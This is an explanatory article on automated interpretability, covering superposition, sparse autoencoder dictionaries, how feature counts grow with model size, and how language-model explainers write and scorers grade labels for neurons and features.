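# Stronger explainer models and growing feature counts in automated interpretability

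## Neurons, features and the models that label them

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the internal parts of another. A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers without an engineer choosing them, so they come without names or comments, and the model's builders cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. To investigate, interpretability researchers take one small part of the network, collect the texts on which that part is most active, and try to describe what those texts have in common.

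For years people described neurons by hand. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it had used GPT-4, then its strongest model, to write and grade a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2. The company argued that inspection by hand does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Since then the number of parts to describe has grown far beyond GPT-2's neurons, partly because models are larger and partly because many researchers came to doubt that the neuron was the right part to describe.

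### What a neuron does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, carries along a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer of the network takes that vector as input and adds something to it. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the neurons are the MLP's hidden units. In the simplest version, neuron $j$ takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector $r$, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU:

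$$a_j = \text{ReLU}(u_j \cdot r + b_j)$$

Here $u_j$ holds the neuron's input weights, $b_j$ is the constant, and $a_j$ is the neuron's activation on that token. Newer models use a smoother function than ReLU and allow values below zero, but the activation is still a single number. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the unit's output after the nonlinearity. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. It adds nothing when its activation is zero.

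One reason to expect individual neurons to represent concepts is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons' axes different from any other directions in the space, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that it encourages a network to align its concepts with them. In image models, some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but such neurons seemed rare in large language models. In a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are usually called polysemantic. A short label for one has to list several unrelated things or leave most of them out, and a high activation does not reveal which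 of them was in the text.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or combination of neurons. If concepts outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives polysemantic neurons from this pigeonhole argument. The extra directions fit because, although a space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

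A network can represent three concepts in only two dimensions by giving them directions in the plane 120 degrees apart. Each concept present in the text adds an arrow of length 1 in its own direction. To read a concept back, we project the total onto its direction and set negative values to 0. With one concept present, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, so the reading is exact once the negatives are removed. With two present, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, which are the right concepts at half strength. With all three present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, and the errors that arise when they do are called interference. If one of the three directions lies along the horizontal axis and we treat that axis as a neuron, all three concepts change the neuron's value, so it is polysemantic.

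Elhage and colleagues observed small networks learning arrangements of this kind during training. They gave a network five concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

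A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Its inputs contain one of four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one concept only, the network predicts that case perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two concepts, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation and that most neurons in modern models are readable after all. Superposition is best treated as a contested hypothesis, but it gave the field its main tool.

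### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

If concepts are directions, and only a few are present at any one token, then it should be possible to recover them by searching for a large set of directions of which a few at a time add up to the observed activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that learns such a set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their input was the vector $x$ of $D$ numbers in the residual stream halfway through the model, at one token. The encoder turns it into $F$ new numbers, where $F$ is much larger than $D$:

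$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, F$$

The vector $W^{\text{enc}}_{i}$ holds the weights that detect feature $i$, and $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a constant that sets how strong the evidence must be before the feature registers at all. The result $f_i(x)$ is zero for almost every $i$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the few that are not:

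$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

Here $W^{\text{dec}}_{i}$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the model's activation space, $b^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The $F$ directions together form the dictionary. From here on, a "feature" is one dictionary entry together with its activation on each token. "Unit" refers to either a neuron or a feature where the difference does not matter.

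Training minimises the average over many tokens of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_{i} \rVert$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the other penalises using many features at once, and the constant $\lambda$ balances them. The penalty includes the length of $W^{\text{dec}}_{i}$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce it without using fewer features, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

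Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to about 34 million features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Anthropic has compared this arrangement to written English, in which features combine neurons as words combine letters, and an internal state of the model combines features as a sentence combines words. The comparison is a little generous, because up to 35% of the variance can fall outside the dictionary and because the training objective rewards sparse reconstruction, which is only a proxy for the understandable features that researchers want. Templeton and colleagues say they do not know how to balance sparsity against accurate reconstruction, or how they would tell if they had got the balance right.

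An SAE also doesn't label its features. One feature in the largest dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but training produced only a direction and an index number, 31164353. A person or a model still had to read the texts that activated it and name it.

### Subject, explainer and scorer

Automated labelling involves three roles, which OpenAI introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The subject model is the one being studied. The explainer is a language model that receives examples of a unit's behaviour and writes a label, a short text saying what the unit responds to or causes. The scorer is a language model that tries to predict the unit's behaviour from the label, so that the label can be graded. One model may fill two roles, as GPT-4 did for OpenAI.

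In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the procedure with a single SAE feature. They first run a large body of text through the subject model and its SAE and keep the passages where the feature is active, such as "will return to about its", "and a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer receives these passages with the activating words marked. The label it writes describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

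The scorer then receives the label and five fresh snippets, without being told which of them activate the feature. It answers yes to one about needing to go back, one about the term "regression" and one about game species being driven somewhere, and no to a baritone's name and to a phrase about students entering. Agreement with the SAE's actual activations is what raises the label's score. (Other scorers predict an activation value for every token instead of a yes or no.)

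The example is simpler than a real run, in which the explainer receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, drawn from a sample of 10 million tokens. A typical feature is active in fewer than one snippet in ten thousand. The example's label is also broader than the snippets it is based on, nearly all of which involve going back. Whether that breadth is a mistake or a correct generalisation depends on borderline cases like the game species, not on clear ones like the baritone's name.

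### The hope, the worry and three tests

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development" and predicted that as future models became more intelligent and more helpful as assistants, "we will find better explanations". If so, labelling would get easier as AI gets stronger, which is rare in safety research. There was some early evidence for this, as more capable explainers got higher average scores. But GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, the vast majority scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or better. The method also worked less well on larger subject models.

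The labeling work may grow as explainer models improve, because a stronger explainer usually arrives along with stronger models to explain, and these have more units. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their 34 million features were "orders of magnitude short" of all those in Claude 3 Sonnet, and warned that the sheer number would be a difficulty even if every other problem were solved. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. His figure is an informed guess, but any plausible correction would still leave too many for human annotators to label.

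Whether explainers keep pace with this growth is three separate questions, about money, label quality and verification. Good news on one is often mistaken for good news on all three.

The money question has a simple form. If $N$ is the number of units, $w$ the cost of writing one label and $c$ the cost of checking it, then

$$\text{total cost} = N \times (w + c)$$

When $N$ grows tenfold, the total cost stays the same only if $w + c$ falls tenfold. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million features, and the cost of one of their cheaper checks, which tests each label on 100 snippets, at $588 per hundred thousand. At those rates, checking costs nearly thirty times as much as writing, so an explainer ten times as expensive would raise the total by about 30%, and a free one would lower it by about 3%.

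Quality depends on whether a typical unit's label, written by the best explainer available at the time, predicts the unit's behaviour at least as well in a large subject model as in a small one. Label quality varies widely even within one subject model. Paulo and colleagues published a label about feminine pronouns and nouns that scored 0.95 when the scorer used it to pick out activating texts. Another of their labels, "various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", scored 0.70, and it is hard to see how an investigator would use it. Even an accurate label may leave out what matters. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences, and a label that mentions only the full stop does not distinguish the two.

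Verification means establishing whether the labels are good. Labels that are accurate and inexpensive to produce still fail on this count if nobody can tell them from inaccurate ones. A score is evidence, but it covers only the texts in the sample. OpenAI cautioned that a high-scoring explanation might do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because it describes a correlation and not a mechanism. The scorer is also a language model, and its errors may coincide with the explainer's. People can check the scorer, but only on a small scale. Paulo and colleagues, whose pipeline wrote millions of labels, had human raters judge 81 of them.

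## How many features a larger model needs

When the units are neurons, the model's architecture fixes the $N$ in the cost formula. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose neurons OpenAI labelled in 2023, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. It has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only one and a half times as many neurons, because each of its neurons has far more weights.

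Features follow no such rule. Whoever trains the SAE chooses how many features the dictionary has and where in the model to train it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, put the usual width at 16 to 128 times that of the vector the SAE decomposes, with a separate SAE for each layer and often for several sites within a layer. With $L$ layers, $S$ sites per layer and $F$ features per dictionary, the total is

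$$N = L \times S \times F$$

### Counts from 2023 to 2026

The largest dictionaries of 2024 each covered a single site. Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million features at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. More recent open releases cover whole models with narrower dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP at every layer of five Gemma 3 models from Google. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen models.

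| Year | Subject model | Unit | Layers × sites × width | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | neuron | 48 × 1 × 6,400 | 307,200 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | neuron | 32 × 1 × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | feature | 1 × 1 × 33,554,432 | 34 million |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | feature | 1 × 1 × 16 million | 16 million |
| 2025 | Gemma 3 270M | feature | 18 × 3 × 262,144 | 14 million |
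| 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | feature | 62 × 3 × 262,144 | 49 million |
| 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B | feature | 28 × 1 × 32,768 | 0.9 million |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | feature | 64 × 1 × 81,920 | 5.2 million |
| 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | feature | 48 × 1 × 131,072 | 6.3 million |

The Gemma rows count one wide dictionary per site. McDougall and colleagues also released narrower dictionaries, versions at other sparsity levels, and transcoders, which are SAE-like networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. A wide transcoder at every layer would add another 16 million features to the 27B model's count.

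These totals are a poor guide to how many concepts a model has. Gemma 3 27B has a hundred times the parameters of Gemma 3 270M but only 3.4 times the features, and the whole increase comes from its extra layers, because the dictionaries are equally wide. Qwen3.5-27B is about the same size as Gemma 3 27B and has roughly a ninth as many features. Neuronpedia is a public site that hosts both suites, along with dictionaries for models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Olmo 3 32B. In autumn 2026 it offered a search over 50 million features and other vectors, which is about the total for Gemma 3 27B alone.

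Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many layers Claude 3 Sonnet has. If it had 80, like the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, a 34-million-feature dictionary for each layer would give 2.7 billion features in total, but many would be near-duplicates. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by combining single-layer ones, they kept selecting features from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They got better coverage by starting at the earliest layer and, for each feature they chose, excluding its closest match in every later layer. Multiplying by the number of layers therefore gives the number of dictionary entries, which is higher than the number of distinct concepts, but they did not report how much higher.

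### Reconstruction error and dictionary size

Gao and colleagues asked how wide a dictionary has to be by measuring how its errors shrink as it grows. They used a variant of the SAE called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest feature activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. They measured the squared reconstruction error and divided it by the error from always guessing the average vector. For GPT-4, the error $L$ of a dictionary with $n$ features fitted this formula, rearranged here:

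$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\, k^{0.26}\, n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}$$

At $k = 32$ this comes to about $1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$, which gives an error of 0.36 for a dictionary of one million features, 0.30 for 16 million, and 0.26 for 256 million. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many features. The 0.20 stays the same however many features the dictionary has, and Gao and colleagues suggest that it may reflect unstructured noise or some other kind of structure in the activations.

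Training compute grows faster than the number of features. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of features. Compute is proportional to features times tokens, so it grows as about $n^{1.65}$, and a dictionary with ten times as many features takes about 45 times as much compute to train. Templeton and colleagues found a similar power law between compute and training loss for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the best way to use more compute was to increase the number of features somewhat faster than the number of training steps.

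The most direct evidence comes from a series of subject models that shared GPT-4's design but differed in size. With $k$ fixed at 32, the larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as features were added. The comparison does not show whether this is because larger models represent more concepts overall or because they use more concepts at each token. If they use more at each token, limiting $k$ to 32 would raise their error at any dictionary width.

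Low reconstruction error does not guarantee a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have an entry for every possible vector, so it could reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature and still explain nothing. At the sizes they could train, reconstruction was also far from perfect. When they replaced GPT-4's real vectors with the 16-million-feature dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

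### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all. To see which concepts get a feature, they took between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they ran a short prompt, took the five most active features, had Claude 3 Sonnet label them, and asked a human rater whether any label specifically identified the concept. They then compared the rater's answers with how often the name occurred in text like the SAE's training data.

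In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (features that activate at least once in a large sample). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By this relation, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. A dictionary of the size implied by Amodei's guess of a billion concepts would therefore include concepts about that rare.

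Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one, offers a possible explanation. If a dictionary's $N$ live features represent the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of these has a frequency proportional to $1/N$, so representing concepts ten times as rare takes ten times as many features. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, this probably also takes ten times as much training text, and so a hundred times the compute. This is steeper than the 45-fold increase implied by the GPT-4 measurements, but Gao and colleagues expect their gentler trend to break down, since each feature would otherwise train on fewer and fewer examples. Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet had taken.

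The billion features may not be a firm requirement, for two reasons. First, a dictionary may still represent a rare concept through a combination of common ones. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state together identify New York City. Second, Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE's training text or the model's sets the threshold, because the two were so similar. If the SAE's text does, an investigator interested in a rare topic, such as an obscure group of pathogens, could train a modest dictionary on documents about it, but this only helps with rare concepts the investigator already has in mind.

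### Two estimates of the total

Templeton and colleagues did not estimate how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, but some of their readers did. These readers guessed that Sonnet resembled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide, and assumed that the number of features a model can represent is roughly the square of that width. This gives about 67 million features.

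If the square is meant as a limit on how many features the residual stream can hold, it is too low in principle. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the number of features can grow exponentially with width, even if the model has to read each one with a weighted sum. Suppose that at most $k$ features are active together and that each reading may be off by at most $\epsilon$. If every pair of feature directions overlaps by less than $\epsilon/k$, the interference from $k$ active features adds up to less than $\epsilon$. Random directions meet this condition once the width $d$ reaches the order of $k^2 \log m$, where $m$ is the number of features. Garg and colleagues also proved that the required width grows nearly as fast as $k^2$ however the directions are arranged.

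The $k^2$ matters a good deal here because Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had up to 300 active features at an average token, and 300 squared is 90,000, eleven times the assumed width of the residual stream. At that density the construction guarantees nothing for a model of this size. But the guarantee is strict, since it requires every feature to be readable in every possible combination, while a real model only has to handle the combinations that occur in text. So the theorem shows that the square of the width is not a general ceiling on the number of features, but it doesn't provide another ceiling. The square makes more sense as a rough limit on learning, because a weight matrix acting on a vector of width $d$ has on the order of $d^2$ entries. But a model has many such matrices, and it is not obvious why one of them should set the total.

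Another estimate is based on how much information a model memorises. If a 70-billion-parameter model stores 6 billion bits of memorised information, and each feature accounts for 12 bits, it needs 500 million features. Both inputs are guesses. Six billion bits is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter, and at one bit per parameter the same calculation gives nearly 6 billion features. The estimate also assumes that each memorised fact needs its own feature. A model could instead store the fact that Paris is the capital of France in the weights that link a feature for France to one for Paris, which would let it store more facts without more features. The person who proposed the 500 million figure doubted that SAEs would work at that scale.

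The two estimates are closer than they look, given the frequency relation. A dictionary with 67 million live features would include most concepts that occur at least once in 67 million tokens, and one with 500 million would include concepts about seven times as rare. Both would still miss rarer concepts.

### Dead features and split features

A dictionary's nominal width can also overstate how many labels it needs. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their 1-million-feature dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one, so the last had over eight times as many features as the second but less than five times as many live ones. The training method seems to have been mostly to blame. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features when they took no countermeasures. They then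 initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and added a training term that made dead features help to reconstruct what the live ones missed. With these changes, only 7% of their GPT-4 dictionary was dead, which left it with more live features than the 34-million Claude dictionary, though that was twice as wide. The Qwen Team reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs.

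Dead features waste compute but need no labels. However, checking whether a feature activates in a sample of 10 million tokens does not distinguish dead features from very rare ones. A feature that activates once in a billion tokens would not activate in 99 out of 100 such samples. If a dictionary were made large enough to capture concepts this rare, the test would therefore misclassify their features as dead.

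Live features raise a different problem. An increase in $N$ combines coverage of new concepts with finer division of old ones, and the total does not show how much there is of each. Features in a wider dictionary are often finer versions of those in a narrower one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponds to two features in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. Wider dictionaries also contain features for some new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

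Splitting can also change what the broad features do. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from earlier work in which a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The lion feature may stop the general one from activating on "lion". The label "words that start with L" is then wrong for the general feature, and its exceptions depend on which other features are in the dictionary.

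There is no agreed limit on how many features a dictionary should have. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one Gemma model's dictionaries, offers widths from 16,000 to a million features. Google generally recommends one of the two middle widths, 64,000 or 256,000, and suggests browsing Neuronpedia to see what each contains. A researcher can make $N$ four times as large by downloading a different file.

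### Dictionaries that disagree

Even at a fixed width, the features an SAE learns depend on its random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the matches that gave the highest overall similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The shared fraction was 42% for Pythia 160M, a small open model, with dictionaries of 32,768 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of 131,000.

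At 42% overlap, training a second dictionary raises the number of distinct features to label from about 33,000 to about 52,000. After nine runs with different seeds on Pythia, about 35% of each dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, a total of about 103,000 features. Some of these had good labels. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 for picking out activating texts. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Overlap rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew, so dictionaries with tens of millions of features may overlap less.

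These results make it hard to regard $N$ as a property of the subject model. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activation space. But the disagreement between runs is less serious than their percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in 5% or fewer. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Their criterion was easier to meet than Paulo and Belrose's because they compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to share a match. Stricter one-to-one matching gave nearly the same result for their SAEs.

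The unstable features also mattered less. They activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their less frequent activation. Removing the stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so the stable features seem to reflect something the model learned.

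Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs lie in much the same lower-dimensional subspace but point in different directions within it. A label for such a feature therefore describes a direction that depends on the run. An artificial example shows how this can happen. They generated data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. More training did not eliminate unstable features in GPT-2, where their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The older kind of SAE, with the sparsity penalty that Templeton and colleagues used, had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

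Researchers can avoid labelling many of these accidental features by training several dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from a number of seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of the original width from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. For a model like Claude 3 Sonnet, training even one wide dictionary takes a lot of compute, so several runs may require more than anyone wants to use.

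## How a label is written and scored

In the standard pipeline, the explainer receives one batch of examples for a unit, writes one label and never revises it. Paulo and colleagues describe such a pipeline in enough detail to reproduce, and most of the settings below are theirs. They applied it to SAE features from two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### From activations to a label

The pipeline runs 10 million tokens of general text through the subject model, in passages of 256 tokens, and records where each feature is active. This step determines which features can get a label. In Gemma 2 9B dictionaries of 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never activated on this sample, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. Only 5% stayed inactive when the passages were 1,024 tokens long, as in the SAE's training. When the text resembled the training data more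 closely, 1% stayed inactive, even with short passages.

For each feature that activates often enough, the pipeline selects 40 snippets of 32 tokens, in which the active tokens can be anywhere. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives each snippet as ordinary text with double angle brackets around the active tokens and a list of their activation strengths underneath. In one of the prompt's few worked examples, the active tokens are idioms such as "over the moon", with strengths of 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Under the instructions, the explainer should briefly describe the pattern, not list the marked words, and it can ignore uninformative snippets.

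Bills and colleagues had used a different layout, with each token on its own line, followed by its activation. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and showed the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most.

Many of the settings mattered little. With 10 snippets instead of 40, the median score on fuzzing, one of the measures explained below, fell from 0.76 to 0.73, and 60 snippets did no better than 40. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered the score by about 0.01. Asking the explainer to reason step by step barely helped, and EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, had reported in 2024 that it made the explainer focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. Snippet length is a more serious limit. If a feature responds to text a hundred tokens earlier, a 32-token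 snippet will not include that text, and Paulo and colleagues left such features for later work.

### Which snippets the explainer sees

A feature may activate on thousands of snippets, strongly on some and weakly on others. The pipeline can show the explainer only the strongest, a random sample of all of them, or an equal number from each tenth (decile) of the range of activation strengths. This choice can change the label completely, and two features of Gemma 2 9B show that neither extreme is always better.

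One feature responds to the word "buffer". Given only the snippets that activated the feature most strongly, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given snippets sampled from the whole range of activation strengths, it wrote a label that also covered zones and cushions, the words "buff" and "buffs", and the television heroine Buffy. The second label was less tidy but more accurate, scoring 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the first.

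The other feature responds to leftover food. Given the strongest snippets, the explainer wrote a label about food and events involving food, "often mentioning leftovers", which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given a sample of the whole range, it instead described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, where guessing gives about 0.5.

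Over several hundred features, labels written from a wider range of activation strengths scored slightly better. The median fuzzing score was 0.77 with snippets from every decile, 0.76 with random snippets and 0.73 with only the strongest. The scoring snippets also came from every decile, however, which favours the labels written from wider samples. Paulo and colleagues note that this advantage would disappear if the test used only strongly activating text, as earlier evaluations often did. An investigator who cares mainly about a feature's strong activations might reasonably prefer a label written from the strongest snippets. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that pipeline choices dominate the variance in scores, so two published scores are hard to compare unless their settings match.

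### Simulation and ablation scoring

A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad. It picks out most of the texts that activate the feature (high recall), but many of the texts it picks out do not activate it (low precision). The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall. A good score should penalise both mistakes, and current methods differ in how well they do this.

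The oldest is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced. The scorer receives the label and a text and predicts the unit's activation on every token, usually as a number from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

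Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means the two have almost no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions does not affect the score. If the true values are all 8 or 0, and the scorer predicts 4 for every 8 and 0 for every 0, the score is still 1.

Most units are inactive on most text, so a random sample would contain few activations to predict. Researchers therefore usually use top-and-random sampling, which mixes the most strongly activating texts with random ones. This can give overly broad labels high scores. Suppose the sample has five 20-token passages, each with one active "stop", and five random passages without the word. A scorer using the label "the word stop" predicts every activation correctly and gets a correlation of 1. Random passages seldom contain an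 inactive "stop", as in "bus stop", but if all five did, the correlation would fall to 0.70. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which puts 19 evaluation methods into one framework, reports that top-and-random sampling fails its sanity checks.

Simulation can also give a low score to a label that scores well on another measure. One Gemma feature's label, about URLs that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the label did not specify where in each URL the feature was active and the scorer had to guess. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), lists eleven studies that use simulation, more than for any other measure. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high simulation score may reflect the scorer's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the label.

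The correlation also gives an error the same weight whether or not it matters to the subject model. Ablation scoring corrects this. Bills and colleagues ran the subject model with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones, and compared its next-token predictions with the normal ones. Atkinson and Feucht write the score as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

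In this formula, $m(x)$ is the model's normal predictions on the text $x$, $m(x, n{=}s(x))$ is its predictions when neuron $n$ has the simulated activations, and $m(x, n{=}\mu)$ is its predictions when the neuron always has its average activation $\mu$. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and equals 0 when they are identical. AvgJSD is its average over token positions. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged. A score of 0 means they preserve the predictions no better than the constant average does, and a negative score means they do worse.

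Ablation scoring needs extra runs of the subject model for every label, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Ablation scoring involves the model's output, but it does not test whether a label describes the neuron's effect. If the neuron in OpenAI's full-stop example is used to count sentences, a scorer that knows only "full stops" can still reproduce its activations. The rest of the network then uses those activations to count, so the label gets full marks without mentioning counting.

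### Detection and fuzzing

SAE features are inactive on nearly all text, and Paulo and colleagues argue that whether such a feature activates matters more than how strongly. They therefore treat the label as a classifier that separates activating snippets from others. They use the name "detection" for the yes-or-no test in the earlier example, where the scorer judged five snippets at a time. A full test in their comparisons uses 100 activating snippets, ten from each decile, and 100 random ones that do not activate the feature.

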